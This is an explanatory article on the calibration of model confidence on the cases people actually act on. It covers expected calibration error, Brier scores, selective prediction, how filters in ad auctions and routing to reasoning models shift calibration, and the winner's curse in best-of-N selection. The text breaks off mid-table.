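# Calibration on the cases where a model's output is acted on

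## Calibration, and how acting on some cases changes it

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. A weather service is calibrated if it rains on about 60% of the days when it gives a 60% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability it states. The idea developed in meteorology and statistics. It now matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people and programs decide what to do with an answer partly based on the confidence that comes with it.

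Researchers usually check calibration over all of a model's outputs, but people rarely act on all of them. For example, a program might forward only the answers with confidence above 90%, or a trader might bet only where a forecast differs from the market price. These answers aren't a random sample, so a model whose confidence is about right overall can be far too confident on the ones people act on.

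### Stated confidence and how to check it

A model's stated confidence is the probability it assigns to its output being correct, or to an event happening. For language models, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the probabilities a model computes for each word or word fragment it writes, the confidence figure it writes when a user asks for one, and looser signals such as hedging. The internal probabilities may be well calibrated when the written figures are not, or vice versa.

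Asking a model to state its confidence works even with commercial models whose internal probabilities are hidden. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave eleven models multiple-choice questions and asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 in every option, rescaling the numbers if they did not add up to one. Across all the question sets, the models' average confidence in the option they rated most likely was 88%, and 79% of those answers were right. The signed gap is the observed frequency minus the mean stated confidence, here −9 percentage points, and a negative gap means overconfidence. The models date from 2025 and earlier and include GPT-4o, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current models.

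A signed gap of zero is not yet calibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The same eleven models were too confident on hard tests and not confident enough on easy ones. The standard definition therefore asks for agreement at each level of confidence separately. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

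Few answers in a finite set share exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. As Guo and colleagues point out, the plain diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point well below the diagonal could represent five answers or five thousand.

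Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed frequency | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 800 | 480 | 60% | 0 points |
| 0.90 | 150 | 120 | 80% | −10 points |
| 0.98 | 50 | 40 | 80% | −18 points |

The usual way to boil such a table down to one number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It takes the gap in each bin, drops the minus sign, and averages over bins weighted by their size:

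$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ the total. For the table that gives 0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 18 = 2.4 points. This is a low figure. Researchers generally regard an ECE above 20 points as high, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). But the weighting has done a lot of work here. The worst bin is off by 18 points and contributes less than one point to the total, because it holds only a twentieth of the answers.

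The Brier score, introduced in the US Weather Bureau paper *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It needs no bins, and lower is better. For an answer at 0.90, the squared difference is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster who believes the chance is $q$ gets the best expected score by stating $q$. The expected score for stating $p$ is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest at $p = q$. The Brier score for the 1,000 answers is 0.227.

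### Calibrated and no help

People want calibrated probabilities because they can use them directly to make decisions. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day means a loss of 0.1 and going without one on a wet day means a loss of 0.9, so carrying one is right whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast can apply that rule to the stated probability without adjusting it.

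Calibration is easy to achieve. The model in the table is right 640 times in 1,000. A model that gave the same answers and attached 0.64 to every one would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but it would be useless for choosing cases because nothing would separate an answer worth trusting from one worth checking. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also points out that always stating the average (the "base rate") satisfies the definition of calibration. The constant model's Brier score is 0.230, only slightly worse than the original model's. The score combines a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for separating likely successes from likely failures, and a term that depends only on the base rate. For the original model these come to 0.003 − 0.006 + 0.230. For the constant model, the penalty and the credit are both zero.

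Accuracy is a different matter again. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% is calibrated, and so is one that is right 95% of the time and always states 95%. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 200 private multiple-choice questions to fifteen models and report that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. That headline is thin, because the two models in question, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, both have a Brier score of 0.103 after rounding. Their human volunteer makes a better illustration. With a minute per question the volunteer got 70.5% right, against 82.7% for Gemini, and still scored 0.105. That can only happen if the volunteer attached fairly low figures to the wrong answers. (ffrench-Constant and colleagues subtract accuracy from confidence, so overconfidence has a positive sign in their results.)

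Ranking means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the actual values. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Subtracting 0.3 from every confidence would make a calibrated model underconfident but leave its AUROC unchanged.

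A recent experiment in mathematics shows how far ranking and calibration can diverge. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and then had it try. After an audit, 87 problems remained. The model's mean stated probability on these was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%), a signed gap of −51 points. Its ranking was still better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated 75% or higher and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for 17 problems would do well to start with those 17, but would be wrong to expect 13 solutions. The ranking result is uncertain because there were only nine successes and some of the problems shared a method of proof. The model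 also proposed only problems it rated at least 50%, so the experiment doesn't measure its calibration below that.

### Acting on some of the answers

Selective prediction means letting a model answer some cases and abstain on the rest or hand them to somebody else. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes its essence as giving up coverage for accuracy. The formal set-up in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) combines a model that produces answers with a selection rule that accepts or rejects each case. The accepted cases form the acted-on set. Coverage is the share of all cases that are accepted, and selective error is the share of accepted cases that the model gets wrong. A stricter rule lowers coverage and, if it ranks correct answers above wrong ones reasonably well, lowers selective error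 too.

Suppose a user acts only on answers with a stated confidence of 0.90 or above. Coverage is then 20%, or 200 of the 1,000 answers. Their mean confidence is (150 × 0.90 + 50 × 0.98) / 200 = 92%, but only 160 are right, so accuracy is 80% and selective error is 20%. The signed gap on the acted-on set is therefore −12 points, although the model's overall ECE is 2.4 points. The model and the rows of the table haven't changed. The gap is larger because the acted-on set excludes the 800 answers at 0.60, whose confidence exactly matched their accuracy and so lowered the overall ECE.

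How much this hurts depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose the user needs 85% accuracy to break even. Under a scoring rule from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025), a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering raises the expected score exactly when the chance of being right is above $t$. With $t$ at 0.85, a wrong answer loses about 5.7 points. Based on the stated confidence, the user expects 184 right answers and 16 wrong ones, for a total of about 93 points. The real counts are 160 and 40, for a total of about −67, which is worse than the 0 points from always abstaining.

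Raising the threshold does not help this user, because the 50 answers at 0.98 are also only 80% right, so no threshold on this model's confidence reaches 85% accuracy. Correcting both 0.90 and 0.98 to 0.80 would prevent the loss by showing that none of the answers is good enough to act on. To gain points, the user would need a model that ranks its answers better. A user who breaks even at 75% loses 3 points per error and still gains 40 points overall, far fewer than the 136 that the stated confidence implied.

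Calibration is useful when someone reads the confidence as a probability, so its effect also depends on the form of the selection rule. If the user had asked for the most confident fifth of the answers, whatever their figures, the same 200 would have been selected before and after any correction that kept their order. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) tests this directly on altered images. It refits the confidence with Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a smooth rising curve learned from labelled cases. When the threshold was a quantile, set at the level that had accepted 80% of the unaltered development images, the refit changed no acceptance decision in any of 88 pairings of model and data source. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, the same refit cut selective error from 7.9% to 5.4% on one of the sources.

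Real models often resemble the table, with the worst gaps at the highest confidence levels. In the proof-based tests of *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, the two highest of five confidence levels had the largest errors for almost every model, though GPT-5.2 was off by less than one point at the very top. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Sol gave 88% of its decisions a confidence of 0.9 or more and made 69% of its errors there, so a 0.9 threshold would have screened out very little. Some models do well at high confidence. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a model called Jev got only 6 of 819 Portuguese answers wrong at 0.97 or above. Large gaps can also occur on a particular topic instead of at a particular confidence level. In the same audit, one multilingual model had an ECE of 4.5 points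 over all its Portuguese cases but 31.2 points on those about dates and times, which is the figure that would apply to a calendar assistant built on that model.

*Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tracks relevance scores in Microsoft's search advertising. A model estimates the probability that an advertisement suits a query, filters discard many candidates, and an auction uses the scores of those that remain. In two regions, the ECE was 1.6 and 1.9 points when the model produced the scores. After filtering, just before the auction, it was 7.8 and 8.1 points, with signed gaps of −7.3 and −7.8, although the model had not changed. The filters exposed existing errors at the top of the scale, as the user in the example did, but they also selected on information beyond the score, which can make even a perfectly calibrated score miscalibrated.

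Somani and colleagues could see this because they had relevance labels for candidates at every stage, including those that never reached a user. Most people who rely on a language model have much less information. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them, let alone results for the cases a particular user would act on.

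Whoever acts on the answers therefore has to measure their calibration, and the order of the steps matters. The user first identifies the acted-on set, which is easy when the rule is a confidence of 0.90 or above and much harder when a person or a chain of filters chooses the cases. The user then picks a measure for that set. One option is selective calibration error, which is calibration error computed on the accepted cases alone. Another is decision calibration, which requires predictions to be right on average within each group of cases that gets the same action. Any measure requires someone to collect outcomes for the accepted answers. The user needs those outcomes to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen limit, and then to correct the confidence of the answers that pass it. Finally, the user tests the whole arrangement in use, because new thresholds and corrected confidence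 figures change which cases people and programs act on.

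## Working out which cases are acted on and whether calibration survives

The first task is to write down the selection rule and everything it uses. For a fixed threshold this takes one line, but most working systems need several. For example, an assistant that drafts replies to customers' emails might pass refund requests to a member of staff, answer the most common questions from a stored page, and send the model's own reply to any remaining email if the stated confidence is at least 0.75. Only the last step uses the confidence. The earlier steps use the topic and how common the question is, either of which could be related to whether the model's reply is right.

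A rule can also choose among several outputs for one case. *Calibrate What You SHIP* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects for image generators that search for a picture good enough to pass a check. The search changes both which requests get a picture and which picture each request gets. Choosing among outputs brings problems that don't arise in the simpler situation, where each case has one output and the rule only decides whether someone acts on it.

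The user then asks, for each item on the list, whether it helps predict which answers are right among those with the same stated confidence. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) treats this kind of question with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with selection as one of the effects. The selected data show the true distribution of an outcome given another variable only if, with that variable held fixed, no path connects the outcome to selection. For calibration, the variable held fixed is the stated confidence.

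### The covariance condition

Write $S$ for the stated confidence, $Y$ for the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) and $A$ for selection (1 if someone acts on the answer, 0 if not). The residual $R = Y - S$ is the error in the stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.80, a right answer has a residual of 0.2 and a wrong one has a residual of −0.8. If the model is calibrated, the residuals average zero at every level of confidence. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) defines selective calibration as the same condition applied only to the selected answers.

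Somani and colleagues prove in a few lines when the first property carries over to the second. Let $c_S = \Pr(A=1 \mid S)$ be the coverage at a given confidence, meaning the share of the answers there that someone acts on. Multiplying $R$ by $A$ keeps the residuals of the selected answers and sets the others to zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}[RA \mid S] = c_S\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid A=1, S].$$

By the definition of covariance,

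$$\operatorname{Cov}(R, A \mid S) = \mathbb{E}[RA \mid S] - c_S\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid S].$$

Substituting the first line into the second and dividing by $c_S$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid A=1, S] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid S] + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R, A \mid S)}{c_S}.$$

The left side is the signed gap among selected answers at a given confidence. If the model is calibrated, the first term on the right is zero, so the selected answers are calibrated exactly when $\operatorname{Cov}(R, A \mid S) = 0$ at every confidence where anyone acts.

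The zero-covariance condition holds when, among answers with the same confidence, those people act on are right as often as those they don't act on. This is because, at a fixed confidence, the residual depends only on whether the answer is right. Whether an answer is right and whether it is acted on are both yes-or-no quantities, and for two such quantities zero covariance is the same as independence.

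The division by $c_S$ is easy to overlook and matters a lot. Survey statisticians know the same identity in another form. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the error of an average over a selected sample as the product of a correlation, a term for the share selected and a standard deviation. For calibrated answers at confidence $s$, with coverage $c$ at that confidence, his formula becomes

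$$\text{signed gap} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{c}} \times \sqrt{s(1-s)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between being right and being acted on. A correlation of −0.05 is small enough to go unnoticed in most data. At a confidence of 0.80 it produces a gap of −2 points if people act on half of the answers, and a gap of about −20 points if they act on one in a hundred. Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and reporting it to a large survey. With a defect that small, self-reports from 2.3 million voters would be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

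### When the rule uses only the confidence

A threshold on the stated confidence automatically meets the condition, as does any rule that combines the confidence with independent randomness. This is because nothing else about the case affects whether it is acted on once the confidence is fixed. McMahan and Muralidharan (2012), in *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms*, made this point about Google's predictions of whether users will click on an ad. Selecting on the prediction can't change the click rate at a given prediction, because that rate is already conditional on the prediction.

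So a model that is calibrated at every level stays calibrated above any threshold. Real models are only roughly calibrated, though, and a threshold changes how much each of their errors counts. Let $p_b$ be the share of all answers in confidence bin $b$, $r_b$ the signed gap in that bin, $\pi_b$ the fraction of the bin that the rule accepts, and $c$ the overall coverage. Bin $b$ then makes up $p_b\pi_b/c$ of the acted-on set, which is never more than $p_b/c$. It follows that

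$$\bigl|\text{acted-on gap}\bigr| = \Bigl|\sum_b \frac{p_b \pi_b}{c}\, r_b\Bigr| \;\le\; \frac{1}{c}\sum_b p_b\,|r_b| = \frac{\text{ECE}}{\text{coverage}}.$$

The model with 1,000 answers had an ECE of 2.4 points, and the user who acted on answers at 0.90 and above had a coverage of 0.2. The bound is therefore 2.4 / 0.2 = 12 points, which equals that user's actual gap. The bound is tight here because the threshold included both miscalibrated rows and excluded only the calibrated one, and both errors were in the same direction. The bound can also be very loose. If the user acted only on the 50 answers at 0.98, it would be 2.4 / 0.05 = 48 points, while the actual gap would be 18 points.

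Even a loose bound helps in interpreting a published figure. An ECE of 2 points limits the acted-on gap to 2.5 points for someone who acts on 80% of the answers, but only to 40 points for someone who acts on 5%. The bound applies only if the ECE was measured on the same sort of cases that the user has and the threshold falls on the edge of a bin. If one bin runs from 0.90 to 1.00 and the threshold is 0.95, the errors above the threshold may be quite different from the bin's average.

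A similar bound holds for selection rules that use information besides the confidence, provided the calibration measure accounts for those rules. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) defines multicalibration error as the largest value of $|\mathbb{E}[(Y-S)\,w]|$ over a chosen collection of weightings $w$, each between −1 and 1. If the collection includes the selection rule itself, with a weight of 1 for the cases it accepts and 0 for the rest, then the acted-on gap is at most the multicalibration error divided by coverage. Ordinary ECE doesn't guarantee this, because it only involves weightings that depend on the confidence.

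### When the rule uses something else

Suppose the email assistant's model gives 1,000 replies a confidence of 0.80 and 800 of them are right, so the model is calibrated. The stored page answers 600 of the questions instead, because they come up often. They are also easy, and the model would have answered 560 of them correctly. The other 400 customers get the model's replies, of which 240 are right, so accuracy on the replies sent is 60%, a signed gap of −20 points. In the notation above, the covariance is (240 − 0.80 × 400) / 1,000 = −0.08, and dividing by the coverage of 0.4 gives −0.20. The gap arises because the stored page removed easy questions and the model's confidence didn't fully reflect how easy they were.

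How bad could it get? At a calibrated confidence $s$, a share $1-s$ of the answers is wrong. The worst possible rule accepts all of the wrong answers before it accepts any right ones. If coverage at that confidence is $c$, accuracy on the accepted answers can't fall below

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \frac{1-s}{c}\Bigr).$$

For the email assistant, the floor is 1 − 0.2 / 0.4 = 50%, so an accuracy of 60% is only 10 percentage points above the worst case.

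| Stated confidence | Floor at 80% coverage | Floor at 40% coverage | Floor at 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 87.5% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.98 | 97.5% | 95% | 80% |

Coverage in this formula is the share of answers at that confidence that the rule accepts, which may be much lower than overall coverage. A rule could accept 40% of all answers but only a tenth of those with confidence 0.90, and calibration alone would then guarantee nothing about the accuracy of that tenth. The guarantee is more useful at very high confidence, because there are few wrong answers for the rule to accept.

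Extra information can also make the score too low for the cases acted on. In an example from Somani and colleagues, 1,000 advertisements have a calibrated score of 0.10, so 100 of them are relevant. A filter keeps 200, including 40 relevant ones, so the score is now half the actual rate of 0.20. A rule that uses the score can also bring in outside information. McMahan and Muralidharan describe an auction that shows an ad if the advertiser's bid times the predicted click rate is at least 1. If two ads have true click rates of 0.7 and 0.1, a prediction of 0.4 for both is right on average. But if the first has a bid of 4 and the second a bid of 2, the auction shows only the first, and users click on it 70% of the time.

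Selection can also improve calibration. *Calibrated Selective Classification* gives a toy example in which a model is calibrated when a feature is present and miscalibrated when it is absent. Accepting only the cases with the feature reduces the selective calibration error to zero.

Even a rule that uses only information the model also saw can break calibration on the cases it selects. Calibration is sure to survive every such rule only if the model's confidence equals the actual chance of being right given everything in its input, which is a much stronger property than calibration. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes a forecaster who treats days as independent and ends up stating the long-run frequency of the event every day. These forecasts are calibrated over all days. But if rain tends to come in spells, and falls on 30% of all days but on 60% of the days after a wet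 one, a forecast of 30% is 30 points too low on days that follow rain, because the forecaster knew the previous day's weather but didn't use it.

By Dawid's main theorem, forecasters who use what they know and whose forecasts follow the laws of probability must expect to be calibrated on any set of days, as long as each day is chosen using only information available when the forecast is made. The theorem is about what forecasters must believe about themselves, and they may be wrong. It also fails if the choice can depend on the outcome, since counting only the dry days could make a rain forecaster look bad.

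*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates how selecting patients affects calibration, using a model that estimates their risk exactly. When selection depended on recorded features, favouring either hard or easy cases, the calibration plot stayed the same apart from extra noise where few patients remained. When selection favoured patients with negative outcomes, the model appeared to overstate the risk.

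### Evidence from language models that reason only when unsure

Many systems now send only some questions to a slower or larger model, which is selection on extra information. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) study models that pick from a list of options and give each one a probability. In one design, the model answers at once, but if its confidence (its top probability) falls below a threshold, it writes out its reasoning and gives a new answer with a second confidence. Zhuang and colleagues prove that if the second confidence is calibrated over all questions, it stays calibrated on those routed to reasoning exactly when routing and correctness are independent given that second confidence.

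In their experiments this often failed. After an ordinary calibration over all questions, nine models that reasoned on 10% to 50% of them had signed gaps of up to −16 points on the routed answers. (The gaps here are accuracy minus confidence; Zhuang and colleagues use the opposite sign.) They also tested seven pairs of models in which the smaller one passed on the 30% of questions it was least sure of, and the gaps on those questions ran from −2.3 to −8.4 points. The likely reason is that a question that looked uncertain at first tends to be hard, and the second confidence doesn't fully reflect this.

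The gap can go in either direction, however. On tasks that need a lot of reasoning, low initial confidence can mark the questions where reasoning helps most, and the routed answers are then more accurate than their confidence suggests. In the public records of another system, where a model passes decisions to a reasoning model when it is uncertain, the gaps on those decisions ranged from −18.1 to +10.7 points across 21 settings.

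Zhuang and colleagues also ran a check that anyone with labelled cases can repeat. Among answers with about the same second confidence, they used AUROC to measure how well the first confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. The better it ranked them, the less accurate the routed answers were compared with unrouted ones at the same confidence, with a rank correlation of −0.88 across 36 combinations of model and dataset. For the email assistant, the equivalent check would be whether replies at 0.80 are right more often for common questions than for rare ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is reassuring but not conclusive, because a variable can be related to correctness without ranking right answers above wrong ones, for instance if answers are worst in the middle of its range.

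Zhuang and colleagues show that a model stays calibrated on the selected cases if its confidence is calibrated given whatever the selection rule uses. It doesn't have to be calibrated given every feature of the input. If the rule uses only the topic and the confidence, for example, calibration within each topic is enough.

### Splitting the gap into three parts

When a gap does appear on the acted-on set, it helps to know how much of it the model had already and how much the selection added. Somani and colleagues split it with an identity that needs only bin shares and bin gaps, before and after selection. As before, $p_b$ and $r_b$ are a bin's share and signed gap among all cases. With a superscript $A$ they refer to the selected cases:

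$$\text{acted-on gap} = \underbrace{\sum_b p_b r_b}_{\text{inherited error}} + \underbrace{\sum_b (p_b^A - p_b)\, r_b}_{\text{composition shift}} + \underbrace{\sum_b p_b^A (r_b^A - r_b)}_{\text{residual shift}}.$$

Inherited error is the signed gap over all cases, before selection. Composition shift occurs when the selected cases are spread differently over the bins, which changes the weight of the model's existing errors. Residual shift is the change within the bins. It occurs when the rule picks answers that are right more or less often than others with similar confidence, and it is the covariance term from earlier, averaged over the bins.

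For the user who acted on 200 of 1,000 answers, the inherited error is 0.80 × 0 − 0.15 × 10 − 0.05 × 18 = −2.4 points. The gap on the acted-on set is −12 points, and the remaining −9.6 are composition shift because the threshold used only the confidence. By contrast, the email assistant's model was calibrated at 0.80, and its whole gap is residual shift.

| Case | Inherited error | Composition shift | Residual shift | Signed gap |
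|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on answers at 0.90 and above | −2.4 | −9.6 | 0 | −12 |
| Email assistant, replies at 0.80 | 0 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Microsoft advertising, region 1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −7.5 | −7.3 |
| Microsoft advertising, region 2 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −7.0 | −7.8 |

The split matters because the parts need different fixes. Correcting the model's confidence over all cases would have removed both the inherited error and the composition shift in the first row. It would not help the email assistant, whose confidence is already calibrated over all cases.

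The three parts add up to the signed gap, not the ECE, so a small total can hide large errors in opposite directions. If a threshold falls inside a wide bin where the model's errors vary, part of the composition shift will show up as residual shift. The calculation needs only two separate labelled samples, one from before the selection and one from after it, so nobody has to follow individual cases through the system. Both samples have to come from the same period and use the same labelling standard, or a change in either will look like an effect of selection.

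### Microsoft's advertising filters

The last two rows of the table come from the Microsoft system whose ECE rose from under 2 points at the model's output to about 8 just before the auction. Somani and colleagues took 25,000 labelled candidates per region at each stage and divided the scores into 50 bins of equal size. Just before the auction, the share of relevant ads at the top of the score range was 6 to 24 points lower than the scores implied.

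The earlier bound could not settle the cause of the gap. With an ECE of 1.6 points at the model's output, a filter that used only the score and kept about a fifth of the candidates could in principle have produced a gap of 7.3 points by concentrating the model's existing errors. The split shows that this did not happen. Inherited error and composition shift together came to +0.3 points in one region and −0.9 in the other, and residual shift accounted for nearly all of the rest. Among ads with similar scores, the filters tended to keep the less relevant ones. A filter can do this without judging relevance, for example if it favours ads that are likely to earn more and those ads happen to be less relevant at a given score.

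The auction then made its own selection, and on the ads that users actually saw, ECE was somewhat lower, at 6.3 and 7.1 points. The errors don't simply pile up from one stage to the next, so a measurement before the auction can't stand in for one after it. (The paper also tests a correction fitted to the candidates that survive the filters.)

### Replays on public data

Somani and colleagues then simulated selection on two public datasets: KuaiRand, with 6.7 million viewings of short videos, and Criteo, with 16.5 million viewings of online ads. On each, they trained one model to predict clicks, calibrated it and left it unchanged. A second model predicted a related outcome, either that the user would watch for a long time or buy. A selector kept 10% of the cases, strongly favouring either the top or the bottom of the second model's ranking. In half of the runs both models used the same features,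 and in the other half the click model lacked information such as the user's history.

| Dataset | Click model's features | Selector favoured | Change in signed gap (points) | ECE, selected cases | ECE, random cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRand | All | Top | +0.41 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| KuaiRand | All | Bottom | +0.50 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Criteo | All | Top | +0.39 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Criteo | All | Bottom | +0.81 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
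| KuaiRand | Fewer | Top | +0.88 | 1.21 | 0.90 |
| KuaiRand | Fewer | Bottom | +0.38 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Criteo | Fewer | Top | +6.80 | 6.85 | 0.61 |
| Criteo | Fewer | Bottom | −7.70 | 7.68 | 0.61 |

Selecting on the click score alone preserved calibration, as did ignoring the second model's ranking, which is what the covariance condition implies. With shared features, the calibration gap moved by less than one point, but by more than random variation would explain. This happened because a trained model only approximates the true probability of a click given its input, and the selector could pick up some of what the click model had missed.

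In the Criteo case with fewer features, users clicked more often than predicted on the ads that the second model ranked as likely to lead to a purchase, and less often on the ones it ranked as unlikely to. The gap between predicted and actual click rates was close in size to the residual shift at Microsoft.

On KuaiRand, by contrast, withholding features from the click model made little difference, and the gap moved in the same direction whichever end of the ranking the selector favoured. Videos at both ends got more clicks than predicted, so those in the middle must have got fewer. When the selector favoured the bottom of the ranking, the selected cases had a lower ECE than a random 10%.

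Somani and colleagues expect the Microsoft failure in any scoring system with several stages. That seems too strong given their own replays, in which the same design produced gaps of around seven points on one dataset and less than one point on the other. A team can learn that calibration might break by listing the inputs the filters use, but it needs labelled outcomes from the selected cases to measure the size and direction of the error.

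## When the highest-scoring of several candidates is used

Many systems produce several answers to one question, score each one and use only the answer with the highest score. For example, a coding assistant might write eight versions of a function and submit the top-scoring one. Engineers call this method best-of-N and the model that scores the answers a verifier. Best-of-N usually produces more correct answers than a single attempt. But the score of the chosen answer tends to be too high, even if the verifier is well calibrated on single answers.

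### The winner's curse

Suppose a company compares ten projects that would each earn £1 million. Its analysts estimate each project separately, with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of £200,000. The company picks the project with the highest estimate. On average, the highest of ten such errors is 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the company expects about £1.31 million and earns £1 million.

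The highest-scoring of several candidates tends to be overestimated, an effect called the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect when someone ranks options by estimated value and takes the top one. The forum article *Optimizer's curse* reproduces the paper's illustration, in which three options all have a true value of zero and the highest estimate averages 0.85 standard deviations above it. The figure grows slowly with the number of options, to 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen.

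Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, explain the bias with Jensen's inequality. Because the maximum is a convex function, unbiased estimates $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ of the true values $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat\mu_1, \hat\mu_2)] \ge \max(\mu_1, \mu_2).$$

The errors don't cancel out, because a large positive error can make an option win, while an option with a large negative error usually isn't chosen.

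Differences between the options' true values weaken the effect. If one project is far better than the rest, it wins almost regardless of the errors, and its own error averages close to zero. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler replaced some simulated figures but confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

Overestimating the chosen option is a different problem from choosing the wrong one. Suppose the company expects £1.4 million from a project that earns £1.1 million, when another would have earned £1.2 million. The estimate for the chosen project is £300,000 too high, which is the error that calibration addresses. The company also loses £100,000 by not choosing the better project, a loss Berman and colleagues call regret. Moving every estimate the same proportion of the way towards the average could correct the overestimate, but it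 would leave the ranking, and therefore the regret, unchanged.

### Why the estimate has to use all the data

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank options by their posterior means. An option's posterior mean is its average true value given the data and whatever was known beforehand. Write $D$ for all the data, $m_i(D) = \mathbb{E}[\mu_i \mid D]$ for the posterior mean of option $i$, and $i^*$ for the option chosen. The choice depends only on the data, so once $D$ is fixed, $i^*$ is fixed too, and

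$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*} \mid D] = m_{i^*}(D).$$

On average, the chosen option is worth its posterior mean, however many options there were. This holds only if the assumptions about how the true values vary are realistic and the posterior mean uses all the data, including the estimates for the options that weren't chosen.

To see why the losing estimates matter, suppose the projects' true earnings vary around £1 million with a standard deviation of £200,000, the same as that of the analysts' errors. On average, half of an estimate's deviation from £1 million is then error, so the analysts should correct an estimate of £1.4 million to £1.2 million. After this correction, each estimate taken alone is right on average. Whether the highest estimate is still right on average once it has been selected depends on why the earnings vary.

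If each project's earnings vary independently, the highest raw estimate averages about £1.44 million. The corrected figure averages £1.22 million, which is also what the chosen project earns on average. The correction leaves no winner's curse, because the other nine estimates contain no information about the chosen project.

Now suppose that all ten projects depend on the state of the economy and would earn the same amount. The highest raw estimate averages £1.31 million and the corrected figure £1.15 million, but the chosen project earns £1 million on average. The correction removes only about half of the error because it ignores the other nine estimates, which in this case contain information about the chosen project. A posterior mean based on all ten would give every project the same value, close to the average of the ten estimates.

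Several answers to one question are more like the second case, because they share the question's difficulty. If a verifier is calibrated, 80% of all the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. But if the other candidates' scores also help predict whether an answer is correct, the rate can be different among answers that were chosen because they scored highest.

### A middling best score points to a hard question

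This can happen without any random error in the scores. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard. Answers to easy questions are equally likely to get a high or a medium score, and answers to hard questions are equally likely to get a medium or a low one. A medium-scoring answer is right 95% of the time on an easy question and 65% of the time on a hard one. Medium scores are equally common on both, so 80% of medium-scoring answers are right, and a verifier that gives them an 80% chance of being right is calibrated.

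Suppose the system writes eight answers and uses the highest-scoring one. On an easy question, the best score is medium only if none of the eight answers scores high, which has probability 1/256. On a hard question, the best score is medium unless all eight score low, so the probability is 255/256. A question whose best score is medium is therefore almost certainly hard, and the chosen answer has about a 65% chance of being right. With $N$ candidates and a medium best score, the chance that the question is easy is $2^{-N}$ and the accuracy is $0.65 + 0.30 \times 2^{-N}$.

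| Candidates | Chance that the question is easy, if the best score is medium | Accuracy of the chosen answer | Stated confidence |
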